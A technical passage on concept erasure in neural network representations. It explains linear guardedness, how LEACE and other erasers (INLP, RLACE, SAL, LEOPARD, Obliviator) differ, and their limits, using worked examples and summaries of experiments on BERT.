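When X is ±1 and agrees with Z 60 per cent of the time, the means are 0.4 apart and the variance is 1, so the formula gives 0.029 bits, which matches the exact value to three decimal places. The result depends on the distance between the means relative to the spread of X. A tolerance of 0.01 bits, like the one Zhang and colleagues used for datasets, allows the means to be almost a quarter of a standard deviation apart.

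### Concepts that are numbers

So far Z has been a label. If Z is a number, such as a person's age, *LEACE* claims only for squared loss that zero covariance between X and Z is equivalent to absence for linear decoders. This is the familiar fact that the least-squares regression line is flat when the covariance is zero.

Under other convex losses, a linear decoder can beat the best constant guess even when the covariance is zero. In the example from the first section, Z is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability and X = Z². The covariance is zero, so linear regression does no better than a constant guess. Suppose instead that the loss is 0.9 for each unit by which a guess is too low and 0.1 for each unit by which it is too high, which suits a forecaster who wants a value that Z will rarely exceed. The best constant guess is 2, with an expected loss of 0.2. The linear decoder (X + 2)/3 guesses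 1 when X is 1 and 2 when X is 4, and its expected loss is 0.15. It does better because Z varies more widely when X is larger, even though X gives no information about the sign of Z.

If we treat the same four values as labels, the class means of X are 4, 1, 1 and 4. These means are not all equal, so by the theorem for labels, a log-linear decoder can use X to improve its predictions. Dividing a numerical concept into categories therefore gives a stricter test than regression, at least down to the width of the categories.

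### High accuracy with equal means

The theorem applies to convex losses, so it doesn't cover accuracy. If a decoder answers + when its score exceeds 0, its error on a + example jumps from 1 to 0 as the score rises past 0, and Jensen's inequality doesn't hold for a function with such a jump. In the four-point example, a decoder that answers + when x₁ + x₂ > 1 is wrong only at (−1, −1), so it is right 75 per cent of the time, although the V-information for log-linear decoders is zero.

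A one-dimensional case is more extreme. Let the two classes be equally common, with these values of X:

| Class | 90 per cent of inputs | 10 per cent of inputs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +9 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | −9 | 0 |

Both means are 0, so X linearly guards Z. But a decoder that answers "class 1" whenever X is positive is right for 90 per cent of each class. (A decoder that may use any function is always right, since no value of X occurs in both classes.)

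Log loss can't reflect this success because the few errors are so large. With the score s = X, the 90 per cent of inputs on the right side of the threshold each have a loss of 0.45 bits, and the 10 per cent on the wrong side each have a loss of 13 bits. The expected loss is 1.71 bits, above the trivial loss of 1 bit. Shrinking the weight reduces the loss from the errors, but it also reduces the gains from the correct inputs. At a weight near zero the two effects cancel, because there are nine inputs at distance one on the right side for every input at distance nine on the wrong side.

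Researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of class 1 scores higher than a randomly chosen member of class 0, with ties counted as half. In the one-dimensional case, the member of class 1 scores higher only if it lies at +1 and the member of class 0 lies at −1. This happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9, so the AUROC is 0.81, compared with 0.5 for chance.

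Accuracy and AUROC can also disagree. In the four-point example, every linear score takes values a and −a on the + points and c and −c on the − points. Both sets are symmetric around 0, so neither class tends to rank higher and the AUROC is always 0.5, even though one threshold is 75 per cent accurate.

Machine learning theorists knew the one-dimensional construction well before concept erasure. In *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) place most of each class close to the threshold on the correct side and a small fraction far out on the wrong side. They show that if these outliers are far enough away, minimising any of the usual convex losses produces a decoder that points the wrong way and misclassifies nearly every point. In the case above, a logistic regression would point the right way with outliers at ±8 and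 the wrong way with outliers at ±10. At ±9, the class means are equal and its weight is zero.

Log loss is classification-calibrated. Ben-David and colleagues explain that minimising such a loss also minimises the error rate when the decoder class includes the best possible decoder. The class of linear decoders does not include it here, because the best possible decoder assigns −1 and +9 to class 0 and any values that occur between them or below −1 to class 1, and no single threshold does that.

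When two classes have equal means, a linear threshold can't separate them perfectly, because perfect separation would put their means on opposite sides of the threshold. But its accuracy can be arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. For example, suppose one class has 99 per cent of its points at 1 and 1 per cent at −99, while the other has 99 per cent at −1 and 1 per cent at 99. Both means are 0, and a threshold at 0 classifies 99 per cent of the points correctly.

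High accuracy does require distant errors, though. Suppose the classes are equally common, every correctly classified vector lies at least a distance m from the threshold, and every misclassified one lies at most R from it. If the error rates in the two classes are e₀ and e₁, then class 1 has an average signed distance of at least (1 − e₁)m − e₁R, and class 0 has one of at most −(1 − e₀)m + e₀R. For the means to be equal, the first can't exceed the second, which gives

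error rate = (e₀ + e₁)/2 ≥ m/(m + R).

With m = 1 and R = 9, the bound is 10 per cent, and the one-dimensional case attains it. The bound can be substantial when the vectors have no outliers. For example, if no misclassified vector is more than three times as far from the threshold as the nearest correct one, a linear threshold is wrong at least a quarter of the time. But when correct vectors lie very close to the threshold, m and the bound are both close to 0.

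### What a trained probe would find

The usual method may fail to find a decoder with 90 per cent accuracy even if one exists. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the class means are equal. But if a researcher fits a linear probe to guarded data with a strictly convex loss, such as logistic loss, and reaches the optimum, the probe gives every vector the same score. Its AUROC on those data is exactly 0.5, and its accuracy is that of the best constant guess.

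For a strictly convex loss, Jensen's inequality is strict whenever the scores vary within a class, so any such variation increases the loss. If a logistic regression has 50 per cent accuracy on the data used to equalise the means, that therefore only confirms this result, and is not evidence that every linear threshold performs at chance.

Finding the 90 per cent decoder requires searching for accurate thresholds directly. In one dimension this is easy, because one can try them all. In many dimensions, finding the most accurate linear threshold is NP-hard in general, as Ben-David and colleagues note, which is why practitioners minimise convex losses instead. But this is a worst-case result, and the search may still be feasible for a particular set of vectors. The outliers are also easy to work around. If someone clips X to the range from −1 to 1 before training, the class means become −0.8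 and 0.8, and ordinary logistic regression then finds the threshold at 0. The guarantee does not cover this procedure, because clipping is nonlinear.

Researchers who use the guarantee to measure leakage should therefore name the training loss as well as the decoder class. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) does this. Its main measure of leakage comes from a linear probe trained with a convex loss, a choice it justifies with the theorem in *LEACE*. It adds a nonlinear probe as a stronger check and presents its results as comparisons at matched linear leakage, without claiming that the concept is completely gone.

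### Equal scores and equal decisions

In *LEACE*, "statistical parity" requires only that E[f(X) | Z = z], the average of the score f(X) given Z = z, is the same for every z. In discussions of fairness, by contrast, statistical or demographic parity usually means that a system makes favourable decisions at the same rate in each group.

Suppose a bank uses X from the one-dimensional case as a credit score and approves everyone above 0. Both groups have an average score of 0, so the score has parity in the sense of the theorem, but the bank approves 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other.

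Fairness researchers ran into the same gap when they trained classifiers under parity constraints. Approval rates are awkward to optimise because of the jump at the threshold. *Fairness Constraints* (2015) therefore constrains a covariance between the protected attribute and the signed distance to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with weights θ this is

(1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) θᵀx_i,

which is the zero-covariance condition of the theorem applied to a single direction θ. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes the move as a linear relaxation, in which the score f(x) takes the place of the indicator that is 1 when f(x) > 0.

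Equal approval rates don't guarantee that the covariance will be approximately zero, even in a large sample, although *Fairness Constraints* states that they do. Suppose half of one group scores −1 and half scores +1, while half of the other scores −1 and half scores +3. The bank approves half of each group, but the average scores are 0 and 1, so the covariance isn't zero. Zero covariance doesn't guarantee equal approval rates either, as in the credit score example. Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, found that many such relaxations are unsatisfactory because a model can meet the relaxed constraint and still be "surprisingly unfair".

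Erasing a concept applies the equal-means constraint to every direction at once, which is much stronger than constraining one classifier. It still doesn't equalise decisions, because in one dimension there is only one direction to constrain.

### Guardedness in terms of accuracy

If accuracy is what matters, one can build it into the definition of absence. Ravfogel and colleagues do so by replacing log loss in V-information. Let A_V(Z | X) be the highest accuracy that decoders in V can approach when they see X and answer with their most probable value, and let A_V(Z) be the highest accuracy without X. Then

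I_V^A(X → Z) = A_V(Z | X) − A_V(Z),

and an edit h ε-guards X against Z in terms of accuracy if I_V^A(h(X) → Z) < ε. For two equally common values the gain can be at most ½. With linear decoders it is 0.25 for the four points and 0.4 for the one-dimensional case, so neither representation is guarded in this sense for any small ε.

Ravfogel and colleagues motivate the definition with a decoder that, on balanced data, always gives probability ½ + Δ to the correct value and ½ − Δ to the other. Its accuracy is 100 per cent for any positive Δ, but its log loss, −log₂(½ + Δ), tends to the trivial loss of 1 bit as Δ shrinks. At Δ = 0.003, the gain over the trivial loss is 0.0086 bits, which would fall within a tolerance of 0.01.

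This shows that a single decoder can have perfect accuracy and a near-trivial loss. But V-information depends on the best decoder in V. If this decoder is log-linear, scaling up its weights and bias keeps every prediction correct and sends the loss towards 0, as in the previous section, so the V-information is the full 1 bit. Perfect accuracy and near-zero V-information therefore can't occur together for the unrestricted log-linear class.

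The example needs a class of decoders that can't rescale their confidence, such as the rounded decoders from the same paper. If these can output only 0.51 and 0.49, and X equals Z, the best decoder always predicts Z correctly, but the V-information is only 0.029 bits. Similarly, a logistic regression probe with a heavy penalty on large weights may have excellent accuracy even though its loss barely improves on the trivial loss. With an unrestricted linear class, a gap between accuracy and log loss has to come from errors that add a large loss at any useful level of confidence, like those at ±9.

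For a balanced concept with two values, the accuracy-based definition turns out to be very demanding. Suppose a linear decoder answers "class 1" in some region on one side of a threshold. Its accuracy is

½ + ½ [P(X in the region | Z = 1) − P(X in the region | Z = 0)].

If no linear decoder exceeds 50 per cent accuracy, none falls below it either, because the decoder that gives the opposite answers is also linear and would then exceed 50 per cent. So the same share of each class's vectors lies on each side of every linear threshold, and every linear score has the same distribution in both classes. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, these distributions together determine the distribution of X. X therefore has the same distribution in both classes, which means it is independent of Z.

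With linear decoders and balanced classes, zero gain in accuracy means the concept is absent relative to all decoders, whereas zero gain under log loss means only that the two class means are equal. A trained network almost never meets the first condition by itself, for the reasons given in the first section, so the accuracy-based definition is useful only with a tolerance above zero. Ravfogel and colleagues use the version with a tolerance to bound how much a later binary classifier's decisions can depend on Z.

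If the concept is rare, a representation can be guarded in terms of accuracy and still fail the equal-means condition. For example, for the property that one input in ten has, the gain in accuracy is zero even though the class means differ.

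## Erasing what linear decoders can read

If linear decoders can find a concept in a vector, we can edit the vector until they can't. The usual edit is an affine map r(x) = Px + b, with the same matrix P and shift b for every input, so whoever applies it to a new input doesn't need to know the value of Z. Let C be the cross-covariance matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is Cov(X_i, Z_j). By the equal-means theorem, X linearly guards Z exactly when C is zero. Since

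Cov(PX + b, Z) = PC,

the edited vector linearly guards Z exactly when PC = 0.

Column j of C is p_j(μ_j − μ), so P must send every difference between class means to zero. The columns of C sum to zero, so at most k − 1 of them are linearly independent. An eraser therefore needs to remove at most k − 1 directions for a concept with k values, or one for a yes-or-no concept. The shift b doesn't affect guardedness, and setting b = μ − Pμ leaves the mean vector unchanged.

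The condition is easy to meet with P = 0, but this replaces every vector with the same constant and so erases everything else too. Removing the concept and little else is harder, and a two-dimensional example from *LEACE* shows how the methods differ in this. Let X₁ and Z be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let X₂ = X₁ + Z. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so P must send (0, 1) to zero. P could still preserve X₁, which contains no information about Z.

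### Erasing with trained probes

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) comes from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). It runs a loop:

1. Train a linear probe for Z.
2. Project every vector orthogonally onto the probe's nullspace, which deletes the directions of the probe's weights.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat until a probe does no better than guessing the most common value.

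In the example, the best least-squares probe is x₂ − x₁, which equals Z exactly. Deleting its direction leaves only the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to X₁ + X₂ = 2X₁ + Z. This sum still averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, so a second probe can still detect Z. Deleting the second probe's direction leaves the zero vector, so INLP has erased X₁ along with Z.

The first round fails because the probe's weights don't point along δ = μ₁ − μ₀, the difference in class means. For a yes-or-no concept, the least-squares weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of X. Here δ points along the second coordinate, but the probe also puts a negative weight on the first, because subtracting X₁ from X₂ cancels the noise. INLP therefore removes Σ⁻¹δ, while the condition PC = 0 requires removing δ.

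If the loop continued until the best log-linear probe on the fitting data had zero weights, the class means would be equal and the vectors would be guarded. In practice, researchers stop when accuracy looks like chance or after a fixed number of rounds, and neither stopping rule ensures that the means are equal.

RLACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022), treats erasure as a game between an eraser and a decoder. The eraser is an orthogonal projection P that removes a fixed number of directions, and the decoder has weights θ:

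max over P, min over θ of E[L(θᵀPX, Z)].

RLACE updates P and θ by gradient steps, changing P to raise the loss and θ to lower it. Under log loss, the best decoder's loss can't exceed the trivial loss for any P, and it equals the trivial loss exactly when PC = 0. For a yes-or-no concept with one direction removed, the exact solution is therefore to project out δ. The gradient steps may not reach this solution, so running RLACE doesn't guarantee guardedness.

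### Erasing with class means

Mean projection reaches that solution directly, without a probe. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compute the two class means and project out the difference between them. In the example, the vector becomes (x₁, 0), so X₁ is preserved.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023) extends this to more than two values with spectral attribute removal (SAL). SAL takes the singular value decomposition of C and projects out the n leading left singular vectors, the directions in which X covaries most with Z. When n equals the rank of C, these vectors span all its columns, so PC = 0. A smaller n leaves some differences between the class means. For two values, full-rank SAL and mean projection are the same map. *LEACE* proved that both guarantee linear guardedness, which the original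 papers had not done.

### LEACE: whiten, project, unwhiten

Setting X₂ to zero, as the orthogonal projection does, changes the vector more than necessary. Since X₂ = X₁ + Z, an eraser can remove Z by replacing X₂ with X₁. This also satisfies PC = 0, which requires P to send the columns of C to zero but doesn't restrict where P sends directions outside their span. The mean squared change is E[Z²] = 1, compared with E[X₂²] = 2 for the orthogonal projection.

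LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, finds the smallest such edit in three steps:

1. Whiten: subtract μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2), so that every direction has variance 1.
2. Project: remove, orthogonally, the directions spanned by the columns of Σ^(−1/2)C.
3. Unwhiten: multiply by Σ^(1/2) and add μ back.

If Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that step 2 removes, the whole edit is

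r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ).

(If some direction has no variance, a pseudoinverse takes the place of Σ^(−1/2).)

In the example, Σ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and whitening turns the vector into (2x₁ − z, x₁ + 2z)/√5. The direction to remove is (−1, 2)/√5, and the component of the whitened vector along it is z. Removing this component leaves (2x₁, x₁)/√5, and unwhitening gives (x₁, x₁).

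| Edit | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared change | Linearly guards Z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (s, s), with s = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | No |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | Yes |
| Mean projection, full-rank SAL | (x₁, 0) | 2 | Yes |
| LEACE | (x₁, x₁) | 1 | Yes |

The edit is the smallest possible because LEACE replaces each coordinate of X with its best approximation among the linear functions of X that are uncorrelated with Z. Each coordinate is a separate least-squares problem, so the solution doesn't depend on how we weight the coordinates. The same P minimises the mean squared change under every norm that comes from an inner product. Among affine erasers, it also minimises the mean squared change in the output of any fixed linear decoder.

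For a yes-or-no concept, three of these edits have a common form. Each computes a score bᵀ(x − μ) and subtracts a multiple of some vector a, scaled so that the score becomes zero:

r(x) = x − a · bᵀ(x − μ)/(bᵀa).

This map sends δ to zero exactly when a is parallel to δ, whatever b is. A round of INLP uses the probe's weights Σ⁻¹δ for both a and b, so it generally doesn't send δ to zero. Mean projection uses δ for both. LEACE uses δ for a and Σ⁻¹δ for b, so it moves each vector along the difference in means by an amount determined by the probe's score.

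Belrose and colleagues also derive Oracle LEACE, a smaller edit for cases where Z is known for every vector. It subtracts each vector's class mean and adds the overall mean. This can make Z more readable to an unrestricted decoder than it was before the edit. In the earlier case, where X is ±1 and agrees with Z 60 per cent of the time, plain LEACE sets every vector to 0 because X has only one dimension. Oracle LEACE shifts each class by only 0.2, giving the values 0.8 and −1.2 in one class and 1.2 and −0.8 in the other. The means are now equal, but no value occurs in both classes, so an unrestricted decoder can read Z perfectly. The mutual information rises from 0.03 bits to 1. By the data processing inequality, an edit that doesn't use the label can't increase it.

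### What the BERT experiments found

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP and RLACE on BERT, starting with gender in short biographies. They took one last-layer vector per biography, then measured how well logistic regression recovered gender after erasure and how far each method moved the vectors. LEACE reduced accuracy to chance by removing one direction. They tested INLP and RLACE at eight ranks from 1 to 100, and neither method reached chance at any rank that kept the edit small, although RLACE came close. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster.

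They then looked at a classifier that predicts a person's profession. Its true-positive rate for a profession is the share of people in that profession whom it labels correctly, and this rate can differ between women and men. Erasing gender reduced the root-mean-square of this gap over professions from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. But when they refitted the classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1 per cent and the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the reduction in the gap.

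The vectors were equally guarded in both cases. Women and men can have equal mean vectors over all biographies but different means within one profession, and a refitted classifier can use those differences. The smaller gap of 0.084 therefore depended partly on using a classifier that had not been refitted to the edited vectors.

A second experiment repeated a test by Elazar and colleagues, who had erased a property and observed the model's behaviour. The property here was part of speech, with 18 tags. INLP removed 18 directions in each of 20 rounds, or 360 of BERT's 768, and a probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 directions, one fewer than the number of tags, as the rank of C implies.

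The two erasers also led to different conclusions about where BERT relies on part of speech. INLP damaged word prediction most at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its greatest effect at layer 11. The LEACE result is the better guide, because INLP had removed almost half of the vector and the damage it caused can't be attributed to the loss of part of speech alone. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, also object that INLP introduces random modifications into this kind of test.

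### Preserving a task with SPLINCE

LEACE takes no account of what the vectors are for. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement. Their method, SPLINCE, erases Z while keeping the covariance between the representation and a task label Y exactly as it was:

PC = 0 and P Cov(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y).

If Cov(X, Y) lies in the span of C's columns and isn't zero, no P can do both.

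Suppose the task in the example is to predict Y = X₁ + Z, which is X₂. Cov(X, Y) is (1, 2) before LEACE and (1, 1) after it. To restore the original covariance, SPLINCE must map the vector to (x₁, 2x₁). This mapping causes a mean squared change of 2, the same as the orthogonal projection.

Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE thus turn the vector into (x₁, 0), (x₁, x₁) and (x₁, 2x₁). Each contains only x₁, so a newly trained linear decoder can make the same predictions from any of them. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two erasers send the same set of vectors to zero, a linear decoder refitted without regularisation makes identical predictions after either one. SPLINCE can therefore have an advantage for linear decoders only if the decoder is frozen or its training penalises large weights.

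Even a frozen decoder can lose accuracy when erasure preserves the covariance with Y. A decoder that predicts Y with x₂ has no error before erasure, but its mean squared error is 1 after LEACE and 2 after SPLINCE. The error is larger after SPLINCE because it doubles x₁ to restore the covariance, which overshoots x₁, the best prediction of Y after erasure.

### Counting rounds of erasure

Because INLP often needs many rounds, some researchers have used the number of rounds, or of directions removed, to measure how many directions a network uses for a concept. *Interpreting physics in video world models* (Joseph, Garrido et al., 2026) does this for physical variables such as direction of motion. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong et al., 2026) proves that the inference is invalid.

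The two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose we replace the vector (X₁, X₂) with (X₁, X₂ − X₁), which equals (X₁, Z). This change is linear and invertible, so it preserves all the information, and every linear decoder for one version has an equivalent for the other. But now the first probe points along the second coordinate, which is also the direction of δ. INLP removes that direction and stops after one round instead of two, leaving X₁ intact, even though the concept is the same.

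Jin and colleagues prove the same result for normally distributed variables and for probes trained by least squares or ridge regression. They also built an eight-dimensional case in which erasing the concept required two directions in the original coordinates, but all eight after each of 200 invertible maps that stretched some directions more than others.

Jin and colleagues found a related effect in V-JEPA2, a trained video model. They probed its features for whether a hand is touching an object. The AUROC was 0.822, and applying five invertible maps to the features left it unchanged. But after ten directions were removed, newly trained probes averaged 0.665 on the original features and 0.776 on the mapped ones. Measuring angles by the covariance of X, as the whitening step in LEACE does, makes the number of directions independent of the coordinates if the probe and its regularisation are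 converted too. This fixes one convention, but doesn't make the resulting number the right measure of a concept's size.

*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) runs INLP on 4,096-dimensional activations until the probe's accuracy reaches chance. For each of six personas, it finds 18 to 23 directions in Llama3-8B and 26 to 36 in Qwen2.5-7B. We can't conclude from these counts that Qwen represents a persona along more directions, because a change of coordinates alone could alter them.

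The rank of C, which is the smallest number of directions that achieves linear guardedness, doesn't have this problem because an invertible map can't change it. But the rank isn't a concept's dimension either. In the four-point example, where Z is the sign of x₁x₂, the rank is zero even though Z depends on both coordinates.

### Damage to other features

*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) made the main criticism of erasure by probes. According to *LEACE*, it showed in theory and in experiments that INLP damages useful parts of the vector that are orthogonal to the concept. X₁ in the example is such a part. More rounds of INLP make the damage worse. According to Jin and colleagues, Haghighatkhah's team found that further rounds could act much like random projections once one targeted projection had achieved guardedness.

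Closed-form erasure addresses this part of the criticism well. Mean projection, full-rank SAL and LEACE don't use a probe's weights to choose which directions to delete, and they delete no more directions than guardedness requires. LEACE also changes the vectors the least. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of seven language models, and SAL hurt prediction more than LEACE did in all seven.

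But no affine eraser can preserve task information that lies in the same direction as the concept. To predict Y = X₁ + Z in the example, a linear decoder needs x₂. After any guarded edit only x₁ is available, so the decoder loses at least half of the variance of Y, even if it is refitted. He et al. derive an approximate formula that predicts the loss in task performance from statistics of the unedited vectors. Its predictions tracked the measured losses across 85 pairs of facial attributes.

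The guarantee that the edit is the smallest possible also holds only for squared distance, and a later nonlinear layer may respond strongly to some small changes. In a deep network, researchers therefore have to measure how much damage the edit does.

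## Nonlinear decoders and the cost of stronger erasure

LEACE prevents linear decoders from recovering a concept, but a small neural network trained on the edited vectors may still recover it. To erase the concept more thoroughly, we first need to know what absence means for richer classes of decoders. We can use the equal-means theorem to determine this for any class whose decoders are linear in a fixed set of features of X.

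### Equal means of features

A feature map φ turns a vector x into another, usually longer, vector φ(x), for example the coordinates of x together with all their products. Let V be the decoders of the form Wφ(x) + b. Each is a linear decoder applied to φ(X), so we can use the theorem with φ(X) in place of X. If φ(X) has a finite mean, Z is absent relative to V under every convex loss exactly when

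E[φ(X) | Z = j] = E[φ(X)] for every j.

For quadratic decoders, the features are the coordinates x_i and the products x_i x_j. If the average of each feature is equal across classes, then all classes have the same mean and covariance matrix. The four-point example fails this test because the covariance of x₁ and x₂ is 1 in one class and −1 in the other.

The earlier one-dimensional example passes this test. One class takes the value −1 with probability 0.9 and +9 with probability 0.1, and the other is its mirror image. Both have mean 0 and variance 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9, so no quadratic decoder beats the trivial loss. A cubic decoder does, because the average of X³ is 72 for the first class and −72 for the second. The score x(25 − x²) is negative at both points of the first class and positive at both points of the second, so it separates them perfectly. The V-information is therefore 0 bits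 for decoders of degree one or two and the full 1 bit for degree three.

The number of averages that must agree grows quickly with the decoder's degree. For BERT's 768 coordinates, it is 768 for linear decoders, 296,064 for quadratic ones and about 76 million for cubic ones.

### Parity of k signs

No fixed degree is enough for every distribution. Let X consist of k independent signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Z be their product. The four points are the case k = 2.

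Since x_i² = 1, any polynomial in these signs reduces to a constant plus a weighted sum of products of distinct coordinates. Given Z, any k − 1 of the signs are still independent and fair, because for each setting of them, exactly one value of the remaining sign makes the full product equal Z. A product of fewer than k distinct coordinates therefore averages 0 in both classes. Every polynomial of degree below k then has the same average in both classes, so no polynomial decoder of degree below k achieves a loss lower than the trivial 1 bit. The product of all k signs is Z, so a decoder of degree k can recover Z perfectly.

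With ten signs there are 1,023 such products. All but one have equal class means, and that one determines Z.

Protection against low-degree polynomials also provides little guarantee of protection against neural networks. The parity of the signs depends only on their sum, and a network with one hidden layer of k rectified linear units (which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise) can compute the parity from that sum.

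### Kernels and full independence

A kernel is a function κ(x, x′) that returns the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′), which makes it possible to use infinitely many features without listing them. A class's *mean embedding* is the average of φ(X) within that class. The proof of the equal-means theorem uses only averages and inner products, so it also applies to kernel features. Z is therefore absent relative to the decoders that are linear in a kernel's features exactly when all classes have the same mean embedding.

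The strength of this condition depends on the kernel. The features of the polynomial kernel (1 + xᵀx′)^p are products of degree up to p, so it cannot be used to detect the parity of more than p signs. A kernel is *characteristic* if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), is characteristic, so if the classes have equal mean embeddings under it, X has the same distribution in every class and is therefore independent of Z. A concept that is absent relative to this class of decoders is thus absent relative to all decoders.

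Researchers can estimate how far two classes are from this condition. The squared distance between their mean embeddings is the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD²:

MMD² = E[κ(A, A′)] + E[κ(B, B′)] − 2E[κ(A, B)],

where A and A′ are independent draws from one class and B and B′ from the other. A related measure, the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), is the squared size of the cross-covariance between the kernel features of X and those of Z. For a balanced yes-or-no concept with one-hot labels, HSIC is simply MMD²/8.

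A value of zero establishes independence, but a small value may not even mean that Z is hard to read. For parity, the Gaussian kernel gives exactly

MMD² = 4((1 − q)/2)^k, with q = exp(−2/σ²).

If σ² is set to the average squared distance between two vectors, a common rule of thumb, it equals 2k here. MMD² is then 0.15 for two signs and about 2 × 10⁻¹³ for ten, although X determines Z completely in both cases. The sampling noise in an estimate from 100,000 vectors would be many orders of magnitude larger than the second value. An eraser could therefore make its estimate of MMD² indistinguishable from zero and still leave Z perfectly decodable.

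### Linear erasure inside a kernel's feature space

One way to defend against nonlinear decoders is to map X to kernel features and apply a linear eraser there. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues did this with RLACE in *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space* (2022), and Shao, Ziser and Cohen made a similar version of SAL, called kSAL. Ravfogel and colleagues could protect a concept against decoders that used a particular kernel, but not against decoders that used other kernels.

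Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that these methods guard only against linear decoders in the chosen feature space. In the four-point example, the quadratic features are x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, apart from constants. The class means differ only in x₁x₂, so a linear eraser deletes that feature. The remaining features, x₁ and x₂, have equal class means, but multiplying them recovers Z.

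Choosing a characteristic kernel doesn't fix this. Such a kernel guarantees that X is independent of the concept if the mean embeddings of X itself are equal across classes. But erasure in feature space outputs an edited feature vector, which can have the same mean in every class and still differ in variance or higher moments. The guarantee applies to this vector only if its class distributions still match when a new kernel is applied to it.

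### Matching distributions with a projection

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) take this approach with LEOPARD, the method introduced in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. It learns an orthogonal projection of a chosen rank r, using gradient descent to minimise the MMD² between the classes after projection. For a concept with more than two values, it adds up the MMD² over all pairs of classes. Since the kernel is a sum of Gaussian kernels with five different widths, a true MMD² of zero would mean that the projected vectors are independent of Z. But there may be no useful projection of rank r that achieves this, and gradient descent may not find one if it exists.

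LEOPARD had trouble removing strong linear signals, so Saillenfest and Lemberger added a "cascaded" version that first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE. They tested it on BERT vectors from Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. Before erasure, neural probes predicted gender with 99.4 per cent accuracy and profession with 80.0 per cent. After cascaded LEOPARD had reduced the vectors to 150 dimensions, accuracy was 55.9 per cent for gender and 65.5 per cent for profession. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5 per cent of the time. With 50 dimensions, gender accuracy fell to 54.1 per cent, but so did profession accuracy.

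LEOPARD did less well on DIAL, a set of tweets labelled by sentiment and by dialect (African-American or Standard American English). Even when LEOPARD kept only 15 dimensions, a probe still identified the dialect 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Saillenfest and Lemberger note that a projection may have to remove many dimensions to erase a concept that a network encodes nonlinearly. Every probe in these tests was a multilayer perceptron, a standard feedforward network, so the results don't show that LEOPARD protects against other kinds of decoder.

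### Obliviator and the choice of attackers

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, replaces the projection with a series of small neural networks. Each round has two steps:

1. Train an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and Z, while raising the HSIC between its output and the information to be kept: the original vector, the vector from the previous round and, if available, the labels of a task.
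2. Find smooth functions of the output that covary strongly with the information to be kept but have zero covariance with Z. Use their values as the input to the next round.

With a characteristic kernel, a true HSIC of zero means independence. But training minimises an estimate of HSIC through non-convex optimisation, so it may not bring the true value to zero. The implementation also approximates the Gaussian kernel with 1,500 to 6,000 random features, and no finite set of features is characteristic for real-valued vectors. By the equal-means theorem, even an HSIC of exactly zero would therefore guard Z only against decoders that are linear in those features.

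The evidence for broader protection comes from trained attackers. Akbari and colleagues trained a two-layer network with three random seeds and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel under seven settings, and reported the highest accuracy among the ten runs. Obliviator reduced that accuracy to near chance on Bias in Bios and on two versions of DIAL. In their two main comparisons, the best competing method left it 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

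One of their side experiments shows how easily a weaker test could have misled them. They trained a single encoder with four hidden layers, without the repeated rounds. Neural attackers performed at chance on its output, but a support vector machine reached about 80 per cent accuracy, so the concept was still present and the neural attackers had failed to learn how to extract it. After the second step above reduced the dimension of the vectors, the neural attackers did about as well as the support vector machine.

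### How many bits perfect erasure must cost

How much of X must an eraser give up? Let h be an eraser that receives only X and whose output h(X) is independent of Z. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(h(X); X) = I(h(X); Z) + I(h(X); X | Z) = I(h(X); X | Z) ≤ H(X | Z).

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) proves this bound for vectors with finitely many possible values. Since H(X | Z) = H(X) − I(X; Z), perfect erasure removes at least as many bits as X carries about Z. For a yes-or-no concept, this minimum is at most 1 bit.

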